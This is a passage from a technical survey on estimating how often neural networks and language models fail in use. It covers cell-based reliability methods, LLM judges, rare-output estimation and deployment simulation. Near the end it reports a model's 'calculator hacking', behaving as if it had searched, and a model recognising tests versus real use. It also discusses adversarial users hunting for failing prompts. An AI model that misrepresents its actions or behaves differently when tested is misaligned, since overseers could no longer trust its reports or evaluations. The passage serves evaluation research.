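where w_i is the share of use that falls in cell i and λ_i is the chance that the network mislabels an input from that cell.

### The procedure on a small example

Siemens Mobility, a rail technology company, published the example as a challenge. Each input is a point in the unit square and has one of two labels, which could stand for red and green traffic lights. The assessor trains a network on a set of labelled points and then has to bound the probability that the network mislabels the next point.

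The tester first chooses the cell size. The method assumes r-separation, meaning that any two inputs with different true labels are at least 2r apart, where distance is the largest difference in any one coordinate. A square cell whose radius, from centre to side, is below r therefore cannot contain inputs with different labels. For the example, Zhao and colleagues estimate r as 0.004013 from the smallest distance between two differently labelled points, and choose a cell "radius" of 0.004, although 0.004 is the full side of the cell. They also do not mention halving the smallest distance, as their definition requires. The cells are still small enough, because a cell narrower than the smallest distance cannot contain two data points with different labels. The square divides into 250 × 250 = 62,500 cells.

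The weights come from kernel density estimation, which places a small bell curve on each data point and averages the curves. In two dimensions the estimated density at a point x is

p(x) = (1/(nh²)) Σ K((x − x_j)/h),

where the x_j are the n data points, K is the bell curve and h, the bandwidth, sets its width. The weight of a cell is the density at its centre times its area, 0.000016. This step needs no labels.

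Each cell then needs a true label. If all the data points in a cell have the same label, the cell takes that label. If the cell contains no data points, the tester runs the network on random points in the cell and takes the majority answer as the true label. If the cell contains points with different labels, because the estimate of r was too high, the tester sets λ_i to 1.

The tester estimates the error rate λ_i in the other cells by drawing points uniformly at random from each one and counting the network's answers that differ from the cell's label. Suppose the density at a cell's centre is 1.5 and the network gets 30 of 1,000 points wrong. The cell's weight is 0.000024 and its error rate is 0.03, so it adds their product, 0.00000072, to the pmi.

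Both factors are estimates, so each has a variance V. The tester finds the variance of the weights by refitting the density to resampled data. If all the estimates are independent, the variance of the pmi is

Σ (λ_i² V[w_i] + w_i² V[λ_i] + V[w_i] V[λ_i]),

and the 97.5% upper bound is the estimate plus 1.96 times the square root of this sum. At 0.04 seconds per cell, the whole calculation takes about 42 minutes.

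### Results in two dimensions

Zhao and colleagues also tried the method on two artificial sets of points, one sparse and one dense:

| Data | Test error | Average error over all cells, unweighted | pmi |
|---|---|---|---|
| Siemens example | 0.0180 | 0.0030 | 0.0049 |
| Sparse points | 0.0800 | 0.0080 | 0.0083 |
| Dense points | 0.0079 | 0.0047 | 0.0052 |

The unweighted average is the pmi for a user whose inputs are spread evenly over the square. In the Siemens example, the network makes most of its errors near the middle, where the border between the two labels runs and most of the data lie. Weighting by use therefore raises the figure from 0.0030 to 0.0049. The sparse points are spread almost evenly, so weighting hardly changes their result.

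The gap between the pmi and the test error is harder to explain, because the test error is an unbiased estimate of the same probability if the test points come from the same distribution as use. Yet the test error is nearly four times the pmi in the Siemens example and almost ten times for the sparse points. Zhao and colleagues conclude that the network is robust, meaning that small changes to an input seldom change its answer. But robustness cannot make a network fail less often than it does on ordinary inputs, so the calculation must be missing errors.

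The upper bound does not allow for this. The published bound for the Siemens example is 0.004899, against an estimate of 0.004891. It equals the estimate plus 1.96 times 0.000004, the figure in the column headed "variance", but the formula calls for the square root of the variance. If the column does contain variances, the bound should be 0.0088. It more probably contains standard deviations, because with the published bandwidth of 0.2 the formula cannot give a variance above 0.000001, even from a single random point per cell. In that case the arithmetic is right, but the bound is far too close to the estimate. If the true value were 0.0049, a test of 1,000 points would have less than a 1 in 100,000 chance of producing an error rate of at least 0.018.

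### Labels for cells without data

The most likely source of the missing errors is the majority vote. Suppose the network mislabels every point in a block with sides of 0.05, which covers about 156 cells. If all inputs are equally likely, the block adds 0.0025 to the true failure probability. But if none of its cells contains a data point, the network's wrong label wins the vote in every cell, and the block adds nothing to the pmi.

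Labelled points in the block do little to improve the cell method's estimate. Among 1,000 labelled points drawn from use, two or three would fall in the block on average, and a plain count of errors would correctly estimate the block's contribution to the failure probability at about 0.0025. In the cell method, each of those points corrects the label of only its own cell, so together they add about 0.00004 to the estimate. The results fit this explanation, since the gap between test error and pmi is widest for the sparse points, where few cells contain data, and narrowest for the dense ones.

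Zhao and colleagues justify the vote by assuming that the network does better than random guessing in every cell. With two labels and plenty of random points, this assumption is enough for the correct answer to get more than half the votes. With ten labels, random guessing is right 10% of the time. A network that correctly answers "cat" for 30% of a cell and wrongly answers "dog" for 40% beats random guessing, but the vote still picks "dog". Zhao and colleagues call the assumption strong if the network does worse than guessing in some failure regions, and say that such regions would require a new detection method or more inputs labelled by people.

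The assumption that each cell has only one true label can also fail. The estimate of r comes from the closest pair of differently labelled points, so it can only shrink as data accumulate. For the dense points it was about 0.002. If two classes meet along a border, some cells will always contain both. A border that crosses the square from side to side passes through at least 250 of the 62,500 cells, or 0.4% of the area, about as large as the pmi. Dong and colleagues recommend re-estimating r as new labelled data arrive and redrawing the cells when it changes much.

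### Weights and their errors

The density estimate shows how often each kind of input occurs in use only if the data were collected in use. Zhao and colleagues assume they were, but accept that this may not hold in practice, since developers often collect equal numbers of training examples per class so that the network learns every class. They can relax the assumption fairly easily, because estimating the density requires only unlabelled inputs, which a camera in service can supply. The weights can then also be updated as use changes while the system runs.

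A bandwidth of 0.2, which cross-validation selected for the Siemens data, spreads each data point over a distance of 50 cells or more. The orchid grower's readings fall in a corner with sides of 0.2 in 90.4% of runs, but this bandwidth would leave only about 12% of the estimated use there. A narrower bandwidth would follow the grower's use more closely but would need more data.

The wide bell curves also make the cells' estimates dependent, because neighbouring cells get their weights from the same data points. The variance formula assumes the estimates are independent. If 500 neighbouring cells all have weights 10% too low, their combined weight is also 10% too low, whereas independent errors of that size would mostly cancel, leaving an error of about 0.4% in the combined weight. Zhao and colleagues concede that independence is hard to justify and keep the assumption mainly because it makes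 the calculation possible.

### From points to images

The number of cells grows exponentially with the number of input values. A CIFAR-10 photograph has 3,072 values, so if each runs from 0 to 1, there would be 5^3072 cells with sides of 0.2, or about 10^2147. Zhao and colleagues therefore train a variational autoencoder, a network that compresses an image into a few numbers and reconstructs it from them. They use 8 numbers for MNIST digits and 16 for CIFAR-10 photographs. They divide this compressed space into cells and estimate the density of inputs in it.

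They measure error rates on full images, because an autoencoder removes the small changes that mislead a network. They take many samples from each cell and test a "ball" around each one, the set of all images in which no pixel differs from the sample by more than a fixed amount. Errors inside a ball can be very rare, so they use multilevel splitting, which Webb and colleagues had adapted to networks in 2019. It breaks a rare event into a chain of more common ones, so that a chance of one in a million, for example, becomes six steps, each with a chance of one in ten.

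They tested only the cells with the highest estimated use, 170,000 for MNIST and 23,000 for CIFAR-10. At the published times per cell, this takes about 20 hours for MNIST and 43 hours for CIFAR-10.

| Images | Test error | Average error over tested cells, unweighted | pmi |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.0235 | 0.107 | 0.037 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.0853 | 0.238 | 0.234 |

For MNIST, most of the use falls in a small part of the compressed space where the network makes fewer errors, so weighting cells by use cuts the estimated failure probability by about two-thirds. For CIFAR-10, use is spread almost evenly over the tested cells, so weighting changes the estimate little.

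Neither figure has a variance or an upper bound, and Zhao and colleagues do not report what share of use the tested cells cover. They suggest testing cells until they cover, say, 99% of use, then setting λ_i to 1 in the rest. That would add 0.01 to the pmi, which matters little for CIFAR-10 but would triple the result for the Siemens example.

For images, unlike in the two-dimensional results, the pmi is above the test error. The probable reason is the assumption that inputs are spread evenly within a small region. In their CIFAR-10 test, Dong and colleagues let every pixel value change by up to 0.1, about 25 of the 255 steps if values run from 0 to 1. An image drawn evenly from this range looks like a photograph with random noise, and networks with ordinary training handle noise poorly. Real photographs of the same scene differ in lighting, angle and focus instead. The pmi of 0.234 is therefore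 closer to the failure probability for a user with a very noisy camera than for one whose photographs resemble the test set. Zhao and colleagues list the true distribution within a small region as an open question.

### A second way of sampling, and two robots

Dong and colleagues now place a ball around each collected image instead of dividing the compressed space into cells. They pick k of the balls at random and average their error rates, weighting each rate by the estimated density at its image. They no longer need a vote to label empty cells, because every ball surrounds an image with a known label.

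But the weighting counts usage twice. Suppose that 90% of a camera's images show daylight scenes and 10% show night scenes, and that both kinds take up equal room in the compressed space. If the network errs on 1% of daylight inputs and 20% of night inputs, its failure probability is 0.029. Images collected from use already include nine daylight scenes for every night scene, so the unweighted average of their error rates is also 0.029. If each daylight image also gets nine times the weight of a night image, the result is 0.012. The unweighted average, which Dong and colleagues plot only for comparison, is therefore the better estimate whenever the data come from use. Their variance formula also divides by k − 1 as though all weights were equal, which understates the uncertainty when a few balls have most of the weight.

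They applied this version to a simulated underwater vehicle that inspects a tank and docks by itself. The vehicle uses YOLOv3, a widely used object-detection network, to recognise six objects in its camera images, including a pipe, an oil barrel and the docking cage. The autoencoder compresses each image from 196,608 values (256 × 256 pixels in three colours) to eight. The reconstructions keep the objects but blur the background, so the density cannot reflect failures that depend on background detail, such as the white trailer against a bright sky. The estimated use was fairly even, so the weighted and unweighted results were similar. Adversarial training lowered both results.

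In the case study, Dong and colleagues use the pmi as one input to a fault tree, a diagram that combines the probabilities of component failures into the probability of an accident. The tree includes chains of events such as a misclassified object leading to erratic navigation, which could then bring the vehicle too close to equipment. They would base the acceptable accident rate on the record of human divers and remote operators, but too little data on that record exists. The pmi covers only the choice of label, and they leave the detector's other tasks, such as locating an object and following it from one image to the next, for later work.

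They repeated the study with a real wheeled robot that recognises five traffic signs. Adversarial training reduced the detector's average precision, a standard score for finding and labelling objects, from 0.98 to about 0.81, and they conclude that such a loss can outweigh the gain in robustness. As a rule of thumb, they treat reliability as the product of how well a network generalises to new inputs and how robust it is around those inputs.

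### Labelling fewer images, chosen better

Counting errors on images from use assumes only that the tester draws the images at random and that people label them correctly, although Zhao and colleagues doubt that any other method is as rigorous as theirs with weaker assumptions. The drawback of counting errors is the cost of the labels, which other researchers have tried to reduce directly.

Li, Cao and colleagues (2019), in *Boosting Operational DNN Testing Efficiency through Conditioning*, give the example of a hospital that wants to use a network trained abroad to judge whether scans show cancer. The hospital can easily collect scans of its own patients, but it may need a biopsy to find each scan's true label. It therefore needs to estimate the network's accuracy on all the collected scans after labelling only a few.

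One approach uses the network's confidence, the score it gives to its chosen label. Li and colleagues put the most confident 80% of images in one group, the next 10% in another and the last 10% in a third, and took 20%, 40% and 40% of the sample from them. For three small networks trained on MNIST, this needed only 20% to 38% as many labels as random sampling for the same precision. They then trained a network on data with the labels of two digits exchanged, such as 8 and 0. Across three such networks, the same approach needed about three to four times as many labels as random sampling. The division of the sample explains this. A network trained on exchanged labels is confidently wrong, and if errors are equally common in all three groups, the variance is

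0.8²/0.2 + 0.1²/0.4 + 0.1²/0.4 = 3.25

times that of random sampling. The approach works if the network suits the images, which is what the test is supposed to find out.

Their main method selects images using the outputs of the network's last layer before the final scores. It starts with 30 random images and adds five at a time, each time comparing 300 random groups of five and keeping the one that brings the distribution of the sample's outputs closest to that of all the collected images. People then label the sample, and the accuracy estimate is the unweighted proportion of correct answers. In 20 experiments with digits, photographs and car steering angles, the method needed 38% to 71% as many labels as random sampling, about half on average, and it kept its advantage when the training labels were wrong. The smallest saving, about 30%, was for a network with 98.7% accuracy. Reliable networks,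 which need the longest tests, may therefore gain the least.

Guerriero, Pietrantuono and Russo (2021), in *Operation is the hardest teacher*, wanted the test to find many errors as well, so that developers could use them for retraining. Their method picks the next image in one of two ways. Four times in five it favours images that look likely to fail, because the network has low confidence in them or because they differ from the training data. Otherwise it picks at random. If the collection has N images and the k-th image had a chance q_k of selection, that step gives the estimate

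z_k = (errors found so far + y_k/q_k) / N,

where y_k is 1 for an error and 0 otherwise. The average of these values estimates θ. Dividing by q_k corrects for the preference, as importance weighting does. The random picks guarantee every image at least a fifth of the chance it would have under random sampling, so no single error can count for more than five times its normal amount.

They compared versions of the method on five networks, with 200 labels per test and 30 repetitions. The last two columns give the mean squared error of the estimate relative to random sampling, so values below 1 are better:

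| Network and images | Errors in 10,000 | Found by random sampling | Found using confidence | Found using confidence and distance | Squared error, confidence | Squared error, confidence and distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNet5, MNIST | 95 | 2 | 45 | 12 | 1.2 | 0.13 |
| LeNet5, MNIST | 132 | 3 | 65 | 24 | 1.6 | 0.06 |
| ConvNet12, CIFAR-10 | 1,934 | 38 | 106 | 71 | 1.6 | 0.36 |
| VGG16, CIFAR-10 | 641 | 13 | 85 | 25 | 7.2 | 2.0 |
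| VGG16, CIFAR-100 | 2,952 | 57 | 131 | 109 | 3.3 | 1.5 |

Using confidence alone finds the most errors but makes the estimate worse in every row, and about seven times worse in one. Adding the distance from the training data improves the estimate for three networks and worsens it for the other two. Guerriero and colleagues describe the precision as close to that of existing methods and often better. That description fits the version that combines confidence and distance, but not the one that uses confidence alone.

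They also tested the method of Li and colleagues, who had reported a stable advantage over random sampling up to 2,500 labels, and got less favourable results. With 200 labels, the method was more precise than random sampling on two of the five networks, and on CIFAR-100 its estimates drifted away from the true accuracy as the sample grew from 200 to 800. The two teams used different networks, and 30 repetitions are few for comparing squared errors, so it is uncertain how many labels the method would save on a new network.

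All these methods estimate accuracy to within one or a few percentage points. The most accurate network in either study still failed on about one image in 100, so the experiments do not show how much labelling the methods would save for a target failure rate of one in 1,000.

### Developments in 2026

Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, estimate the failure probability of a monitor in a self-driving car from the record of its decisions, without using cells or chosen samples. The monitor either allows a planned manoeuvre or intervenes. If it allows the manoeuvre, the recorded drive supplies the true label by showing whether the manoeuvre was safe. If it brakes, the record can't show what would otherwise have happened, so analysts have to simulate it. The paper's artificial example has 50,000 decisions,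 including two unnecessary interventions and two missed ones.

They find that a record that counts failures without separating the two types can lead to dangerously optimistic claims, even when the assessor tries to use it cautiously. They assume credible labels and do not model label errors. They also treat successive decisions as independent, which they accept is an approximation.

Zhao, the first author of the 2021 method, has since turned to language models. His 2026 article keeps the idea of measuring failures among close variants of an input, but as one of six strands of a research programme that nobody has yet validated as a whole. *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models* (2025) cites both the cell method and Nelson's 1978 book. *More Agents, More Reliable?* keeps the weighted sum over parts of the input domain but divides the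 domain by features that predict difficulty, such as task type and available evidence, instead of by distance between inputs.

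## Estimating how often a language model fails in use

A language model writes its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and the software usually draws the next token at random from those probabilities. The same input, which is a prompt or a whole conversation up to the user's latest message, can therefore lead to a good answer on one run and a bad one on the next. The oracle, which accepts or rejects each answer, is a person or, because people are slow and expensive, another language model.

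Language models have no specification against which to judge failures. According to *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models*, people usually count factual errors or disagreement with experts as failures. The paper treats each task as one run, which may include several related prompts. It assumes that the user opens a new chat for each task, so nothing carries over between tasks. This assumption does not hold for long conversations or for agents that work through many steps with tools.

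### A failure probability for every prompt

Random answers turn Nelson's y_i from a verdict into a probability, as inputs that the analyst has left out do for ordinary programs. Suppose that use selects prompt i with probability p_i, and that the model then gives answer o with probability g(o | i). Let b(i, o) be 1 if that answer is a failure and 0 otherwise. The prompt's own failure probability is

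y_i = Σ g(o | i) b(i, o), summed over all answers o.

A run fails when use selects a prompt and the model draws one of its failing answers, so

θ = Σ p_i Σ g(o | i) b(i, o) = Σ p_i y_i.

This is Nelson's sum again.

For example, a shop's assistant might answer three kinds of question, with the same y_i for every prompt of a kind:

| Kind of question | Share of runs | Failure probability y | Contribution to θ |
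|---|---|---|---|
| Order status | 0.90 | 0.001 | 0.0009 |
| Returns | 0.09 | 0.02 | 0.0018 |
| Warranty disputes | 0.01 | 0.50 | 0.0050 |
| All | 1.00 | | 0.0077 |

A tester who asks the same returns question ten times still has an 82% chance of getting ten good answers.

The estimate f/n is still unbiased if the tester draws a new prompt for every run. Repeating prompts makes it less precise. With 1,000 different prompts and one answer to each, the standard deviation is 0.0028. With 100 prompts and ten answers to each, it is 0.0055, because 100 prompts include only one warranty dispute on average.

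### Judges that make mistakes

Suppose that the judge flags a share c of the real failures and wrongly flags a share a of the good answers. It then flags a run with probability

θc + (1 − θ)a.

Suppose the true failure rate is θ = 0.01, and the judge flags a fraction c = 0.8 of failures and a = 0.02 of good answers. Of 10,000 answers, 100 are failures and the judge flags 80 of them, but it also flags 198 of the 9,900 good answers. The reported failure rate is 0.0278, nearly three times the true one.

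For this judge, the reported rate is too high when θ is below a/(1 − c + a) = 0.091, where false alarms and missed failures balance, and too low when θ is above it. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025) derive the same rule for accuracy in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*. If a judge accepts 30% of wrong answers and rejects 10% of right ones, it overstates accuracies below 75% and understates those above.

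Solving the formula for θ gives a correction:

θ = (flagged share − a)/(c − a).

Rogan and Gladen published this formula in 1978, and *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) states it for failure rates, for c > a. In the example, the formula gives 0.0078/0.78 = 0.01, the correct failure rate.

But the analyst has to estimate c and a from answers that people have labelled. Among 200 good answers, this judge would flag four on average. If it flagged two, the corrected θ would be 0.0225, and if it flagged six, θ would be negative. Estimating a to within 0.001 (one standard deviation) takes 19,600 labelled good answers. People who labelled that many answers from ordinary use could estimate θ to within 0.0007 by counting the failures, without a judge. When failures are rare, having people check only the 278 flagged answers takes less labelling and removes the false alarms. The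 analyst then needs only c, to allow for the failures that the judge missed.

According to *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026), using the same labelled answers to correct the estimates for two models can bias the comparison between them. Suppose that a second model also has θ = 0.01, but its style leads the judge to flag 3% of its good answers instead of 2%. Correcting with the first model's figures gives the second model an estimated θ of 0.023.

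A judge that misses most failures is more dangerous. *Catching One in Five* (2026) describes a judge for customer transactions that caught only about a fifth of the known failure patterns and reported no failures in one batch. To bound the true failure rate from a batch with no reported failures, an analyst would have to divide the upper bound by c, the fraction of failures the judge catches. Without human labels nobody knows c, so a reported rate of 0% gives no bound.

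### Failures too rare to sample

If θ = 10⁻⁶, a test of 10,000 prompts produces 0.01 failures on average, so about 99 in 100 such tests find no failures. Ten million uses produce ten failures on average. Showing that θ is below 10⁻⁶ with 99% confidence takes about 4.6 million runs without a failure, by the zero-failure rule.

Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, looked for estimates that need less computation, using models small enough to check the results. The models had one, two or four layers and always output the highest-scoring token, so each y_i was again 0 or 1. They estimated the probability that a model would output one particular token, a harmless stand-in for a harmful answer. The inputs were strings of 21 to 34 tokens, with each token drawn independently, and came from eight distributions, including hexadecimal characters,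 scraps of Python code, English words and Spanish words.

Wu and Hilton estimated the true probabilities by running each model on about 4.3 billion inputs from each distribution. They chose target tokens with probabilities between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁵ and allowed each method 65,536 model calls. With that many calls, plain sampling would produce the most common target 0.7 times on average and the rarest 0.00007 times. The estimates of the true probabilities are themselves rough for the rarest targets, which appeared only about four times.

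Two of the methods search for inputs that trigger the target and use importance weights to correct for the biased sampling. The token-by-token method makes each input token more likely if it tends to raise the target's score, but it misses tokens that matter only in combination. The random-walk method changes one token at a time and favours inputs with a high target score, so it can find these combinations.

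Another method needs no triggering input. It records the model's activations, the numbers that the last step turns into token scores, on ordinary inputs. It splits each set of activations into two parts and combines every first part with every second part, which turns 65,536 runs into 4.3 billion artificial ones. Suppose the target appears only when both parts are unusually large, and each is large in one run in 1,000. A thousand runs would probably include none where both are large, but the million artificial runs made from them would include about one. The estimate is correct if the parts are independent, but the method ensures only that they are uncorrelated, so the real figure may be higher or lower.

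The search methods were the most accurate. The token-by-token method did best on the smaller models and the random walk did best on the larger ones. Combining activations came next. But the search methods often found no triggering input and returned an estimate of zero, for which the scoring formula is undefined. Wu and Hilton therefore adjusted every method's estimates with a curve fitted to the true probabilities, which would be unknown in practice.

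*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) replaces the formula with one that allows zeros and reports that combining activations tends to overestimate rare events. Its method applies multilevel splitting, which the cell method used on images, to activations. It draws samples from a distribution fitted to ordinary activations, keeps those closest to producing the target, perturbs them at random and repeats. When over- and underestimates were penalized about equally, it beat the best earlier activation method on the one-layer and four-layer models and nearly tied on the two-layer model. When underestimates were penalized much more heavily, the earlier method could do better because it tends to overestimate. The new estimate depends on how well the fitted distribution matches the real activations in the tail, where there is little data to check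 the fit.

Both studies concern single tokens and artificial inputs. Wu and Hilton suggest defining longer failures, such as buggy code, as outputs that another model flags. That model's false alarms would then have to be rarer than real failures.

### Extrapolating from the most failure-prone prompts

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, use the fact that a prompt can have a small but nonzero y_i even if every answer so far has been good. They measure y_i for each test prompt, track how fast the highest values rise as the number of prompts grows, and extend the trend to larger numbers of prompts.

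They convert each value to a score, ψ = −ln(−ln y). If the trend holds, the score that one prompt in n exceeds rises in a straight line with ln n. They fit the line to the ten highest scores. In a test of 1,000 prompts, these run from the top 1% to the top 0.1%. Suppose that those two points are y = 10⁻⁶ and y = 10⁻⁴:

| Share of prompts | Their y is at least | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 0.000001 | measured |
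| 1 in 1,000 | 0.0001 | measured |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.0022 | extrapolated |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.017 | extrapolated |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.065 | extrapolated |

Each tenfold increase in the number of prompts multiplies the logarithm of y by the same factor, here 2/3. The product of the first two columns is roughly the amount each group adds to θ. It is 10⁻⁷ for one prompt in 1,000 and about 2 × 10⁻⁷ for one in 10,000, so most of θ comes from prompts that a test of 1,000 would probably not include.

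The straight line comes from extreme value theory, which describes the largest values in big samples. For many distributions, these values follow one of three patterns, and Jones and colleagues assume the Gumbel pattern. A version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet without the usual refusals wrote 100,000 prompts for each of 19 dangerous chemical or biological topics. For most tests, y was the probability that the model under test would output one particular harmful sentence or keyword. Computing this probability takes a single pass through the model instead of thousands of sampled answers.

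They forecast from 100 to 1,000 prompts to as many as 90,000, or 500,000 for the chance of any failure. For comparison, they fitted a normal curve to all the scores instead of a line to the top ten. The table gives the average error in powers of ten, so 1 means a factor of ten:

| Forecast | Line through top ten | Normal curve |
|---|---|---|
| Highest y among the new prompts | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Share of prompts with y above a threshold | 0.8 | 3.7 |
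| Chance that at least one answer fails | 1.3 | 2.5 |

An error of 1.7 is a factor of about 50, but 72% of the forecasts of the highest y were within a factor of ten. If both figures cover the same forecasts, the other 28% were wrong by a factor of more than 3,000 on average. The line underestimated the highest y in 34% of cases, while the normal curve underestimated it in 72%.

Errors were much smaller when the probabilities were larger. With 100,000 generated system prompts (a developer's standing instructions to the model) and multiple-choice questions about actions such as seeking power, the average error in predicting the highest y was 0.06. In a test on Claude 3.5 Haiku with real sampled answers, the average error was 0.17. That test included only topics on which none of 100 prompts had reached y = 0.5. The method correctly predicted whether any prompt in a larger set would reach 0.5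 three times in four.

Extrapolation fails if the rarest prompts differ in kind from the rest. Suppose one prompt in 50,000 contains an odd phrase that always makes the model fail. The phrase adds 0.00002 to θ, or 20 failures in a million uses. A test of 1,000 prompts has a 98% chance of not including the phrase, in which case the ten highest scores would not reflect it. Jones and colleagues also acknowledge that a line fitted to ten points is sensitive to which prompts the test included. They assume that test and real prompts come from the same distribution.

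### Where the prompts come from

Benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test questions, give little information about how often users ask each kind of question. The hierarchical model above, HIP-LLM, therefore applies Brown and Lipow's weighted sum twice, first to the subdomains of each domain and then to the domains. Four older models answered questions from two coding benchmarks and two reading benchmarks. GPT-4o failed 9% of the yes/no questions about short passages and 45% of the high-school reading questions. For a user who asks nine yes/no questions for every high-school reading question, θ is 0.13, and with the proportions reversed it is 0.41.

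HIP-LLM lets subdomains in the same domain share evidence. Suppose the other reading tasks point to a success rate between 0.8 and 0.9, and the analyst gives this evidence the weight of 30 to 100 tasks. If the model succeeds on five of ten tasks in a new subdomain, this range of prior beliefs gives an estimated success rate there between 0.73 and 0.86. With 500 successes in 1,000 tasks, the range would be 0.51 to 0.54. HIP-LLM's experiments took the usage weights from the sizes of the benchmarks, which the paper describes as no substitute for real usage data.

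In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) sampled messages from OpenAI's records of recent ChatGPT conversations, deleted everything after each one, and had an unreleased model write the next answer. A model judge measured how often 20 kinds of misbehaviour occurred in these answers, then measured the rates in real traffic after the release. The study used about 1.3 million conversations between August 2025 and March 2026, and left out business customers, API use and conversations with attached files.

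Most forecasts were within a factor of two to five of the real rate. When a rate changed by at least 1.5 times, the method predicted the direction correctly 84% of the time. For GPT-5.4, however, it was no more accurate overall than assuming no change from the previous model's rates, and it was closer in only 11 of the 20 categories. Its largest error was for "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had searched. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 answers and the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high.

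The estimate θ = Σ p_i y_i can be wrong because users ask different things, which changes the weights p_i, or because the model behaves differently under test, which changes the y_i. Williams and colleagues separated the two causes by regenerating GPT-5.4's answers in its own real conversations, so that only the test environment differed. Those differences caused most of the largest errors, and without them the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5. The researchers suspect that the test generated answers with different software from the live service, which in Nelson's model would count as a difference in input.

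Outsiders can use WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024, in place of private logs. Doing so raised the average error for three GPT-5 models from a factor of 1.75 to a factor of 2.44. That is a modest loss of accuracy, given that the prompts were at least a year older than the traffic they replaced. But WildChat, like that traffic, came from ChatGPT users, so it may suit other companies' models less well.

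A model may also recognise a test and behave differently. When Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to tell tests from real use, it labelled at least 98.9% of conversations from standard evaluations as tests, compared with 5.4% of real ones. It labelled regenerated conversations as tests about as often as real ones, so resampled prompts avoid much of this problem.

Developers who have no real traffic to sample can use a model to simulate customers. *Screen Before You Serve* (2026) describes a company that ran 100 simulated conversations in under ten minutes and found failures in how its assistant called other software. Tools that change stored data returned made-up replies, so the test could not reveal slow responses, lasting changes to records or faults in the systems behind the assistant. Even if simulated customers behaved exactly like real ones, 100 conversations without a failure would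 show only, with 99% confidence, that θ is below 4.5%.

### Users who look for failures

So far P has depended only on the users, but it can also depend on where the model fails. Someone who wants a forbidden answer tries one wording after another and keeps those that work. The same happens with adversarial examples for classifiers, but because a language model's answers are random, sending the same prompt repeatedly can also produce a failure. If a prompt has y = 0.01, a person who sends it 300 times has a 95% chance of at least one failure.

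Suppose this prompt made up one in a billion past prompts, so it added 10⁻¹¹ to θ. If someone posts it online and it becomes one in 10,000 prompts, it adds 10⁻⁶, even though the model has not changed.

The same happens with many different attacks. Suppose θ was 10⁻⁶ in past use, and one user in 1,000 now searches for failures, sends as many prompts as anyone else, and succeeds with 5% of them. The new θ is 0.999 × 10⁻⁶ + 0.001 × 0.05, or about 51 × 10⁻⁶. Almost all the failures now come from these users, who send a thousandth of the prompts. Importance weights cannot recover this figure from old logs unless the logs already contain the successful attacks.

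Jones and colleagues' forecast of the highest y among n prompts suits a user who is searching for failures better than an average does. But their simulated attackers wrote all their prompts in advance and never learned from a refusal. Similarly, the resampled ChatGPT conversations include attacks that users developed against the previous model, but the new model may have weaknesses that nobody has had a chance to look for.
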